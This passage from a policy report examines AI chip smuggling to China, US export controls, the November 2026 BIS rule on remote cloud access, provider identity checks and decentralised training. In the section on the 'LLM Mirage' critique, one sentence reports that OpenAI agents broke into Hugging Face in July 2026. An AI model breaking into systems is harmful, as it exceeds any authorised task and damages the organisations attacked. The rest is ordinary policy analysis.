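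SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting the chips Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. A cluster of 1,024 H100s needs 1.6 to 2.4 megawatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly 640,000 to 960,000 H100s. Newer chips do more computation per watt, which would raise the number of H100-equivalents. The figure also includes most of 2026, so it is compatible with Epoch AI's. SemiAnalysis sells the database behind its estimate, and outsiders cannot check the calculation.

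| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | To November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | Not given |

The first three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology policy, started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based its count of sellers on CNAS's method. If CNAS misjudged the number of sellers, all three are wrong in the same direction.

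Trade records are a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI valued Megaspeed's missing chips at about $34,000 each. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 94,000 chips. That is a fifth of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in those two years, which is a plausible share for one country.

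Nanos and colleagues found a much bigger discrepancy. China records 75 times as much server value coming from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping there. Much of the gap arises because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was sent. The records also mix AI servers with ordinary ones, which anyone may sell to China. But the servers that arrived through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers cost. Nanos and colleagues put the value visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026.

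The export controls leak badly. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of all the AI compute in China at the end of 2025. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together are almost half of the compute available to these companies. But the smuggled chips were only about 3% of the world's stock. Even with them, China had about a tenth of the world's AI compute, although it has many of the strongest AI developers.

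Prices also suggest that the controls restrict supply. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Chinese buyers would not pay that if they could easily get the same chips another way.

### What China makes, and what it turns away

Huawei designs China's best-known AI processors, the Ascend series, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them. Before the end of 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's advanced production lines would process 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Ascend processors, it could make tens of millions a year. Huawei is also building its own factories.

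Actual output will be well below this ceiling, because phones and other products need the same production lines. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which three companies outside China dominate and which US rules also restrict. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it must print fine circuits with older equipment, which is slower and wastes more chips. Epoch AI found that about 10% of recent AI compute went to China, a share that includes everything China made.

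The November rule closes off another way for Chinese designers to get advanced processors. Factories abroad must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, and BIS removed some of the ways they could do so. The rule applies to advanced chip factories, which BIS can watch more easily than data centres because there are far fewer of them.

China's government has refused chips that it could have had. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China since the United States began allowing sales. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had a little under two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so admitting the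 chips in Hong Kong would have increased China's compute by about a third.

Beijing would have little need to hold back the H200s if Chinese companies already preferred domestic chips. It most likely wants to guarantee customers for Huawei and its domestic rivals, even if Chinese AI developers have less compute for a while. Meanwhile, those developers are paying a premium for smuggled Nvidia chips.

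### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese developers have said that limited access to chips holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Such statements should carry some weight, since a company seeking investors has little reason to advertise a weakness, though the ban is also a convenient excuse for falling behind.

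Despite the export controls, the best Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones. One explanation is that their developers have used restricted chips. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in Chinese models. That does not prove smuggling, because Chinese companies could lawfully rent Blackwell chips abroad at the time. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, BIS began reviewing how much Chinese developers were renting, according to Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (August 2026).

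The next table roughly estimates the gap to expect between the two countries by applying the catch-up formula from the university and company example to their compute. About 72% of recent AI compute went to the United States and 10% to China, a ratio of about seven. The last column shows how much longer the delay would become if perfect enforcement removed half of the compute Chinese companies use, slightly more than the share Grunewald estimates is smuggled or rented.

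| Yearly gain in efficiency | Expected Chinese delay | Extra delay if China's compute halved |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 22 months | 8 months |
| 6-fold | 13 months | 5 months |
| 16-fold | 9 months | 3 months |

The calculation assumes that both countries put the same share of their compute into their best models and learn of new methods at the same time. Neither assumption is quite true. American companies publish less than they used to, which should widen the gap. Chinese companies rent compute abroad that the 10% does not include, and they can learn from American models already on sale, both of which should narrow it. Still, the table suggests that closing every leak would gain the United States a few months, and less than that if algorithms improve faster.

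Measuring the gap between American and Chinese models in months also leaves out part of the effect of a chip shortage. Developers need compute to serve customers and run large numbers of AI agents, as well as to train their best models. A Chinese model could be almost as capable as an American one, but China might have only enough chips to run far fewer copies of it. For military planning or automated research, the number of copies may matter as much as the quality of each.

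### Do controls buy time or create a competitor?

Supporters can make a case for the controls even if some chips get through. If a control halves China's compute, American developers stay ahead for longer, and companies and governments have more time to prepare defences before dangerous capabilities spread. China has a tenth of world compute and smuggled chips are expensive, which support this case. But a delay helps only if someone uses it to prepare, and the case is weaker on whether anyone does.

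Opponents argue that the controls created a market for Huawei by leaving Chinese AI developers no choice but to buy weaker domestic chips, which they had little reason to buy before 2022. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, September 2023) judged that the controls were already failing, because SMIC was making advanced chips for Huawei less than a year after BIS had set out to prevent it. In 2026, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis extended the argument to rented chips, writing that Chinese companies with access to Nvidia chips abroad are at least slightly less motivated to use domestic ones.

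China's response to the H20 and H200 complicates this argument. When the United States loosened its controls, China kept many American chips out. It may have learned from the controls that American supply is unreliable. If so, opponents were right about the 2022 controls, but it is too late for looser rules to reverse the effect, and selling China more chips would add to its compute without slowing Huawei down. The argument is stronger against imposing new controls on countries that have no chip industry yet, such as Malaysia and Brazil, than for lifting the existing ones on China.

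SemiAnalysis does not oppose every control. Patel and colleagues thought that rules like the AI Diffusion Rule made the most sense, but that restrictions on rented chips were poorly designed.

American chips abroad may also help China by running Chinese AI models. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) argues that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services gives Chinese models a platform to spread. Many of those models are open-weight, so a data centre in Jakarta can run them on Nvidia chips that it bought with a licence. Export licences can't stop this because they let BIS decide who owns the chips but not whose models run on them.

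### The "LLM Mirage"

The supporters and opponents above mostly agree that the country with more compute will have the more dangerous AI. The "LLM Mirage" critique rejects that assumption and argues that national security risks do not grow in proportion to the compute used to train large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. It says an adversary can build weapons-related AI from specialised data, efficient methods and hardware that anyone can buy, and strict controls on the best chips would do nothing to prevent this.

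Specialised models can be scientifically powerful without much training compute. AlphaFold 2 took less than a hundredth of the estimated training compute of GPT-4. BIS justifies the November rule partly by the danger that AI will help develop weapons of mass destruction, but some of that work might need only models of this size. The critique is less convincing about hacking. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were general-purpose systems working in large numbers, and training and running them took a great deal of compute.

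According to the critique, limits based on compute are also easy to renegotiate, because governments have never settled what counts as turning AI into a weapon. This fits well with what happened between April and December 2025, when the United States restricted the H20 chip, released it, and then allowed sales of the much faster H200. American priorities had changed, partly because of a seller's commercial interests, but the chips were no safer than before.

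### If chips become plentiful outside American control

A growing supply of chips weakens export controls even if the smuggled share stays the same, because more chips reach China. Smuggled chips were about 3% of the world's stock of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the stock reaches 50 million at the end of 2026 and the share does not change, China will have 1.5 million smuggled H100-equivalents, more than twice as many. To keep the number of chips smuggled each year from rising, BIS would have to stop a larger share of smuggling attempts each year, while the number of shipments to check also grows.

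A bigger change would come if Chinese companies began to export good AI chips in quantity. If the controls mainly gain time, they would stop doing so at that point. A Malaysian company that could not get a licence for Nvidia chips would buy Huawei's, and the United States would lose both the sale and its influence over how the company used the chips. The controls would then have been justified only if governments had used the time to build other safeguards.

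If the opponents are right, the controls will bring that day sooner, and the countries now waiting for licences will be among Huawei's first foreign customers. This can be checked over the next few years by tracking what companies in the five countries buy after BIS refuses or delays an application. For now, Huawei cannot meet demand inside China, so it has few chips to offer them.

The "LLM Mirage" critique predicts that losing chip controls would change little for narrow weapons-related systems, whose makers never needed the best chips. It would matter much more for large general-purpose models and for anyone who wanted to run thousands of agents at once.

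If Chinese chips became plentiful, they could still be traced. SMIC and Huawei would make most of them, so the Chinese government could count them at the factory as easily as the United States can count Nvidia's at TSMC. But the United States could no longer set the terms alone. A full record of the world's AI chips would need data from both governments, and a small country could choose whichever supplier asked for less information.

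## Can cloud providers tell regulators who is using large amounts of compute?

Cloud providers can usually tell a regulator which customers have enough compute to train a large model, because they know who pays them and how many chips each customer uses. They normally cannot see what a customer is training. A company that cannot buy a restricted chip can often rent one, and until November 2026 US export rules did not stop Chinese companies from renting any number of these chips in other countries. The rule that now limits those rentals depends partly on information that providers lack.

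### What a provider can see

For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and held six interviews with providers about the data they collect.

| Information | Examples | Do providers have it? | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card | Yes | Customers can falsify much of it |
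| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours used | Yes | Very hard for a customer to alter |
| Cluster measurements | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | Fairly good |
| Server measurements | How busy the chips and memory are | Some do | Fairly good |
| The work itself | Code, training data, model settings | No | Not applicable |

A cloud provider can use billing records alone to calculate the most compute a customer could have used. Suppose a customer rents 2,000 H100s for 60 days, which is 2.9 million chip-hours. The chips would perform about 10^25 FLOP at peak speed, or about 4 × 10^24 at a more realistic 40% of peak. The provider can therefore rule out a training run of 10^26 FLOP on those chips without looking at the customer's work. But the bill does not show whether the customer trained one large model, trained fifty small ones or ran a chatbot.

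Measurements of a computing cluster can help a provider tell what a customer is using it for. During a large training run, thousands of chips stay busy at a nearly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, while little data passes to or from the internet. Researchers have trained software that uses such measurements to distinguish ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that it would do as well in a commercial data centre, because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Even with 95% accuracy, a provider that classified 1,000 large jobs would get about 50 wrong and might report innocent customers to the government. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that large customers declare what they are doing. The provider would compare each declaration with its measurements and look into the doubtful cases.

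Providers open a customer's code and data only with permission, to keep the cluster working, or when the law compels them. A technique called confidential computing might one day let a customer prove a single fact about its work, such as whether it ran a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

### Providers as intermediaries

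Governments already rely on banks to keep records and report suspicious payments. Heim and colleagues propose a similar role for cloud providers. Providers would protect models from theft, record who uses large amounts of compute, check that developers' reports to the government are true, and cut off customers who break the rules.

Overseeing AI through cloud providers has practical advantages over regulating every developer or every chip. A handful of providers serve most developers, and each can ignore nearly all of its customers because they use too little compute to train a frontier model. A provider can also withdraw access at any time, whereas a government cannot easily recall a chip after export.

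Reporting by cloud providers works less well when the provider has a reason not to report accurately. Google trains its own models in its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in developers that rent from them. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that such partners may both gain from false reports. They suggest outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licences for the providers themselves.

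Investigating a provider can be slow, as the Megaspeed case shows. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed's sites the next month. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. A customer register would have helped little, because Megaspeed itself would have kept it.

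### The identity rule proposed in January 2024

The Commerce Department tried to put part of this system into law in January 2024. Its proposed rule would have made American cloud providers, and foreign companies that resell their services, verify the identity of every foreign customer and find out who ultimately owned it. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

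The proposal covered a student renting one chip as well as a company renting ten thousand. Critics argued that such broad identity checks would do little against hackers, intrude on privacy and drive foreign customers to other countries' providers. Smaller companies had a particular interest in the outcome, and i2Coalition wrote *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) on behalf of cloud, hosting and domain companies, most of them small or medium-sized. Heim and colleagues defended identity checks only for frontier-scale users. They also pointed out that the proposal would not have required providers to check American customers.

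The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the underlying executive order on AI in January 2025. The United States has since put cloud identity checks into its export controls instead. When it began reviewing sales of certain chips to China case by case, it required the Chinese recipient to screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026), and the November 2026 rule goes much further.

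### How the remote-access rule works

For years the main obstacle to controlling compute rentals was legal. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing time is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, but BIS acted before the Senate did. Its new § 744.24 leaves most of the old interpretation in place and applies the control to the chips inside the data centre.

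Under US export law, a company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will supply a large amount of compute to certain foreign companies. Knowledge includes awareness that this is highly probable, and a seller cannot escape the requirement by deliberately avoiding the facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including who indirectly owns them.

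The control covers customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore counts as Chinese. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the control applies wherever the data centre is located. It therefore reaches well beyond the five countries that now need licences for the chips themselves.

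A large amount means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the combined processing performance of all the relevant chips. Operators must count linked data centres together, meaning sites that share resources and balance work as a single system. If an operator rents 400 H100s to a Chinese company at each of two linked sites, each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP and the total is over the limit.

Whether an operator must also add together the compute of different customers matters a great deal. Ten unrelated Chinese companies with 100 H100s each would jointly exceed the limit, but none would come close alone. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to compute for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment on the threshold and on how operators should calculate the total.

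The duty continues after the sale. If a Malaysian data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents too many of them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if someone else originally imported the chips. The duty also applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or posts to show people, because it does not consider them a comparable security threat. This exemption is hard for a provider to apply because recommenders run on the same kinds of chips as language models, and a company such as ByteDance develops both. The provider can tell exactly how many chips ByteDance uses, but to know what ByteDance runs on them, it would probably have to rely on the company's own account or on classification methods that nobody has shown to work at this scale.

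BIS decides licence applications case by case, without presuming it will refuse them. That gives legitimate customers a chance, but an operator cannot know in advance which tenants it may keep. Data centres that were already over the limit when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one may be unable to get more American chips. BIS also made claims about the legal status of earlier rentals. Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable, and they may make some operators nervous about describing their past business in an application.

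### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit. To convert the limit into training compute, divide it by the number of bits in each operation and multiply by the share of peak speed that the chips achieve and by the length of the run:

FLOP = (12,000,000 ÷ 16) × 10^12 × 0.4 × seconds

The 16 is the assumed bit length of the numbers the developer trains with, and the 0.4 is the assumed fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. The factor of 10^12 is needed because TPP is measured in trillions of operations. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, which gives about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The next table repeats the calculation for the newer B200, using the rental prices given earlier for Runpod's H100s and for B200s on the spot market.

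| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of one chip | About 15,800 | About 36,000 |
| Chips at the limit | 760 | 330 |
| FLOP in 90 days | 2.3 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | 385 days | 385 days |
| Rent for 90 days | $6.5 million | $3.5 million |

Faster chips do not raise the amount of computing that the limit allows, because fewer of them fit under it, but they do make that computing cheaper. The other assumptions affect the result more. At 30% of peak speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 17 months. With 8-bit numbers at 40% of peak speed, it would take a little over six months, because TPP, unlike a FLOP threshold, takes the number of bits into account. The calculation also assumes that every chip works on the same run without breakdowns.

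A Chinese company just under the limit could therefore train a model at the European Union's threshold in roughly a year, but would need more than ten years to reach California's. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of 10^26 FLOP takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of peak speed. Using the H100's published peak speed, the same run would take about 38,000. By either figure, the BIS limit is at most one-fiftieth the size of the cluster needed for such a run.

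The limit is also low compared with earlier American policy. President Biden's executive order required companies to report clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. BIS has reason to be stricter because it is trying to keep compute from a rival, whereas the order required domestic reporting.

BIS limits how much computing a customer can do per second, not the total. This limit is simple to check because a provider needs only a list of chips. But the rule treats a customer that rents 700 H100s for a week the same as one that rents them for three years, although the second can do about 150 times as much computing. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers track both the rate and the total.

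### A fixed limit allows more each year

Better algorithms let a developer do more with the same 760 chips. The table shows the effect after two years if BIS doesn't change the limit, assuming gains of threefold a year, as estimated for older models, or sixfold, as estimated more recently.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 90-day run at the limit would match, in today's FLOP | H100s needed to match 760 today |
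|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 × 10^25 | 84 |
| 6-fold | 8.4 × 10^25 | 21 |

At the sixfold rate, a 90-day run under the limit two years from now could produce a model that would take close to 10^26 FLOP to train today. The real gain may be smaller, since some new methods help most in very large runs.

BIS could lower the limit to compensate, but 21 H100s would fill fewer than three of the eight-chip servers that Nvidia lends to American researchers. At that limit, the government would need ownership checks on ordinary university departments and small start-ups. Providers could still count the chips as accurately as before, but there would be too many customers to investigate, almost all of them harmless.

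### More providers and cheaper clusters

Identity checks by cloud providers would still work if compute became cheap. However, they depend on there being few enough providers to supervise, and on most large users renting their chips, because a company that owns its cluster has no provider to report it.

At $34,000 each, 760 H100s cost about $26 million. If the computation a dollar buys keeps growing by 40% a year, the same performance will cost about half as much in two years, and many more companies could afford to become providers with clusters above BIS's limit. The world may have 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, enough for about 66,000 clusters of 760. Five American companies own most of the chips today, so a regulator can cover a large share of them by dealing with five compliance departments instead of thousands.

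A customer may use several providers for ordinary reasons such as price or reliability, and each provider sees only part of what the customer is doing. Regulators would have to combine the providers' records to find the customer's total compute use, which is difficult unless the records use the same format. Heim and colleagues want providers to report to a common standard and to share limited information with each other.

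When the owner of a data centre rents chips to a reseller, which rents them on to its own customers, the owner knows only the reseller. BIS covers "direct or indirect" access, so owners have to look beyond the company that signed the contract. Each company relies more on what the next one reports as the chain of resellers gets longer.

### Who pays for the checks

Checking a company's ownership costs about the same whether it wants to rent eight chips or eight thousand. If a thorough check cost $2,000, it would add little to the price of a $6.5 million rental but would double the price of a $2,000 research project. A small provider also has fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of lawyers and software.

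Parker Poe (2026), a law firm, described similar difficulties with another US export rule. That rule extends restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies, and the government suspended it for a year in November 2025. The firm said that cloud companies had never designed their compliance programmes to trace owners, and that no screening tool on the market could add up ownership stakes across the US lists. The remote-access rule is somewhat simpler because it depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered, but operators still have to trace ownership to find that out.

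Heim and colleagues expected their scheme to have little effect on competition, because it would cover only customers running workloads that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. BIS's limit is far lower, at $3.5 million to $6.5 million for 90 days, so their expectation does not apply to it. Small providers may turn away Chinese customers, or any customer whose ownership is unclear, to avoid the trouble. If those customers move to the largest clouds, oversight becomes easier and the market becomes more concentrated.

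The effect on users in poorer countries depends on whom providers must check. The 2024 proposal would have required identification from a Kenyan student renting one GPU but not from an American student doing the same. The November rule covers Kenyan customers only if they have a parent company in a listed country. The list includes some very poor countries, such as Haiti and the Democratic Republic of Congo, though few companies there could afford 760 H100s.

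Indirect effects are more likely. A start-up in a country with patchy company records may be unable to prove who owns it, and a cautious provider can turn it away. Governments that want to widen access through rented compute would have to prevent this, for example by letting small users skip the ownership check. That is safe only if small users do not count towards a provider's total. This is another reason for BIS to settle how operators should add up their customers.

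### Privacy and foreign governments

Limiting checks to very large users reduces privacy problems, because European data protection law mainly protects individuals and the customers who rent thousands of chips are companies. Records of when and how heavily a customer uses its chips can still reveal something about its research, so providers would have to protect these records.

Reporting is harder when the customer and the provider are in different countries. A German company renting from an American provider may not want its plans passed to the US government, and it has some grounds for suspicion. In 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. China's intelligence law likewise obliges Chinese companies to help the state. The European Court of Justice has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data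 to the United States. The law firm Parker Poe warned that European privacy law and China's law against foreign sanctions may forbid companies from collecting the ownership data that American rules require.

Heim and colleagues suggest that when a customer is based in an allied country, providers report to that country's government, which would then share some of the information with the United States. They would prefer an international body like the one that coordinates rules on money laundering. Without common rules, customers could avoid the checks by renting in another country. American control over chip supplies makes this difficult at present, since a country that refused to cooperate could lose access to Nvidia's products.

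### The first weeks

The November rule has already led companies to delay or cancel cloud contracts, and it may also change how they run their data centres. Morrison Foerster advised companies with several sites to consider keeping compute for Chinese customers separate from compute for other customers. Companies that do so will find it easier to show BIS how much compute each group uses.

Much of the effect on rents will come after the February deadline. If BIS refuses most applications, Chinese companies will have to give up rented chips in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia, and operators will need other customers. Local start-ups might then be able to rent more capacity, perhaps at lower prices. But some operators borrowed to build for large Chinese customers and may be unable to repay their loans if they rent out only eight chips at a time.

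## What can be done with a small cluster of chips?

Export limits, identity checks and training-compute thresholds are all based on the assumption that dangerous work needs a large cluster. A customer with eight or sixteen chips is far below every limit described so far. That customer can't train a frontier model but can run one of the best downloadable models. Several groups have also trained models by pooling small clusters over the internet.

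### Why training normally needs fast links

Training a large model takes far more memory than one chip has. For each parameter, the chips store its value, the latest correction to it and several running averages, which usually take up 16 bytes in total. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) applies this figure to Marin, an openly developed model with 535 billion parameters. Marin needs about 8.6 terabytes, and a B200 chip has about 0.2 terabytes available, so holding the model during training takes at least 44 chips.

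Those chips also have to exchange results constantly. In the usual method, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different text. Each group calculates a gradient, a list of how much each parameter should change, and the groups average their gradients before the next training step. Chips inside one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and servers in the same data centre exchange tens, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. A home internet connection is hundreds or thousands of times slower.

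Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over home internet connections. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange of gradients would take about eight days. The training run needed about 235,000 exchanges, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

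### Communicating less often

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, from 2023, cuts the number of exchanges. Each cluster starts from the same parameters, θ, and trains alone for *H* steps. Cluster *m* ends up with slightly different parameters, θ_m, and sends only the difference, Δ_m = θ − θ_m. The method averages the differences from all *M* clusters, uses the average to update θ, and sends the new θ back to everyone:

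Δ = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_M) ÷ *M*

With *H* = 500, the clusters exchange data 1/500 as often, and Epoch AI reports only a small loss in quality. The loss grows with the number of clusters. Going from one cluster to eight wastes about a third of the compute. If that trend continued, 10,000 clusters would need six times as much compute as a single site to train an equally good model.

Developers can also send less data in each exchange. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) sent only the largest changes and rounded them heavily. This cut each exchange for their 72-billion-parameter model from 288 gigabytes to about 2, a factor of 146.

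In the original DiLoCo, every cluster still had to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version without this wait. A central program collects updates from whichever clusters are ready, and a cluster that breaks down catches up later. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, eight separate clusters did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for one tightly linked system. Models of up to 9 billion parameters trained this way did about as well on standard tests as conventionally trained ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a shorter account for general readers, adds that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which ordinary connections between data centres can provide.

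Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than the initial training, because much of the work is running the model to produce attempts at a task. For INTELLECT-2, the start-up Prime Intellect combined attempts from more than 800 machines.

### How large the runs have been

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways of training AI across multiple sites that policy debates often confuse. In the first, a single company links its own distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. This helps the largest developers get around local power shortages, and regulators can still identify the company responsible. In the second, which Kryś and colleagues call decentralised training, many owners contribute chips.

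The next table compares three decentralised models with Llama 2, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023. All the FLOP figures except INTELLECT-1's use a standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word). MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Trained over | Training FLOP | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
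| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Internet | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience (first run) | 40 billion | Internet | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | Data centre | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that the method works, since it roughly matches Llama 2 with less compute. But it came about three years later, and its training used less than a two-hundredth of California's compute threshold. According to Import AI's *ImportAI 449*, about 20 participants contributed eight B200s each. Those 160 chips would be less than half of the BIS limit for Chinese customers even if they were all in one building.

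The *Agora* experiment used weaker hardware. Over 40 days, 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model while their owners joined and left hundreds of times. The system was 63% as efficient as H100s in a data centre. It also split the model so that no participant ever held all of it.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest conventional ones. Decentralised runs were growing about 20-fold a year and conventional ones fivefold, so decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that they will continue, because volunteers would have to supply an enormous number of chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have completed a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100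 days. A network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's, worth about $30 billion, could complete a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

The lower of those two figures is already twice the European threshold. If algorithmic efficiency also improves sixfold a year, then in two years a training run the size of Covenant-72B's will produce a model that would take about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP to train today. Decentralised training is therefore unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, but it could well reach capabilities that lawmakers once thought only large companies would have.

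The largest developers show little sign of abandoning big sites. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the gigawatt-scale cluster behind Meta's Muse models. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* takes the industry's demand for such sites as a sign that distributing a training run across sites is still considerably less efficient. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* likewise predicts that companies will build multi-gigawatt sites before they divide a run among distant ones.

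### What governments could do about distributed training

Barnett suggests limiting how much memory a cluster may have before its owner must accept monitoring. In DiLoCo and similar methods, every participant holds a full copy of the model, so a memory limit would restrict the model's size. A 72-billion-parameter model needs about 1.15 terabytes during training, so each Covenant participant needed eight B200s, with 1.6 terabytes in total. The limit would be less effective against systems like Agora, where each machine holds only part of the model, although nobody has yet trained a large model that way.

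Governments could also lower the number of chips an owner may hold without being monitored, but they would then have to inspect many more small owners. Barnett also suggests asking internet providers to look for unusual data transfers and having intelligence agencies search for secret projects. Both would intrude on many people who are doing nothing wrong.

Kryś and colleagues would rather improve cloud identity checks and, like Heim and colleagues, have providers share information. They warn that this work is moving too slowly. They also suggest that export controls cover memory speed and the links inside a server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports doubts about restricting networking equipment, since distributed training now needs only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Those doubts apply mainly to links between sites. Each of Covenant's participants still relied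 on fast links among its own eight chips, so controlling links inside servers is more promising.

Today's decentralised projects also have organisers. Pluralis, the company behind Agora, ran the service that admitted new machines, and Covenant's participants exchanged updates through a commercial storage provider. A court could order Pluralis or the storage provider to stop. Kryś and colleagues note that developers want to remove such central points, and that nobody has a clear way to shut down a network that lacks them.

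### The chips needed to run a leading open-weight model

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so training is only half of the problem. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to become the best open-weight model in the world. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the company released the weights in early November.

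Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters with 8-bit weights. Eight bits are one byte, so the weights take up 2.8 terabytes. Users can round them to 4 bits to halve the memory, usually with some loss of quality. The table divides each memory total by the roughly 0.2 terabytes available on a B200 and uses the spring 2026 spot price of $4.95 per chip-hour.

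| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | B200s needed | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 terabytes | 29 | $144 |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 15 | $74 |
| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 8 | $40 |

The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, so a practical 8-bit installation would be two servers with eight B200s each. Those sixteen chips are about 5% of the BIS limit for Chinese customers. Smaller models need less hardware. NVIDIA (2026) has published a guide to running what it calls frontier-class models on eight DGX Sparks, desktop machines with 128 gigabytes of memory each. Kimi K3.1 Pro would not fit on them even at 4 bits.

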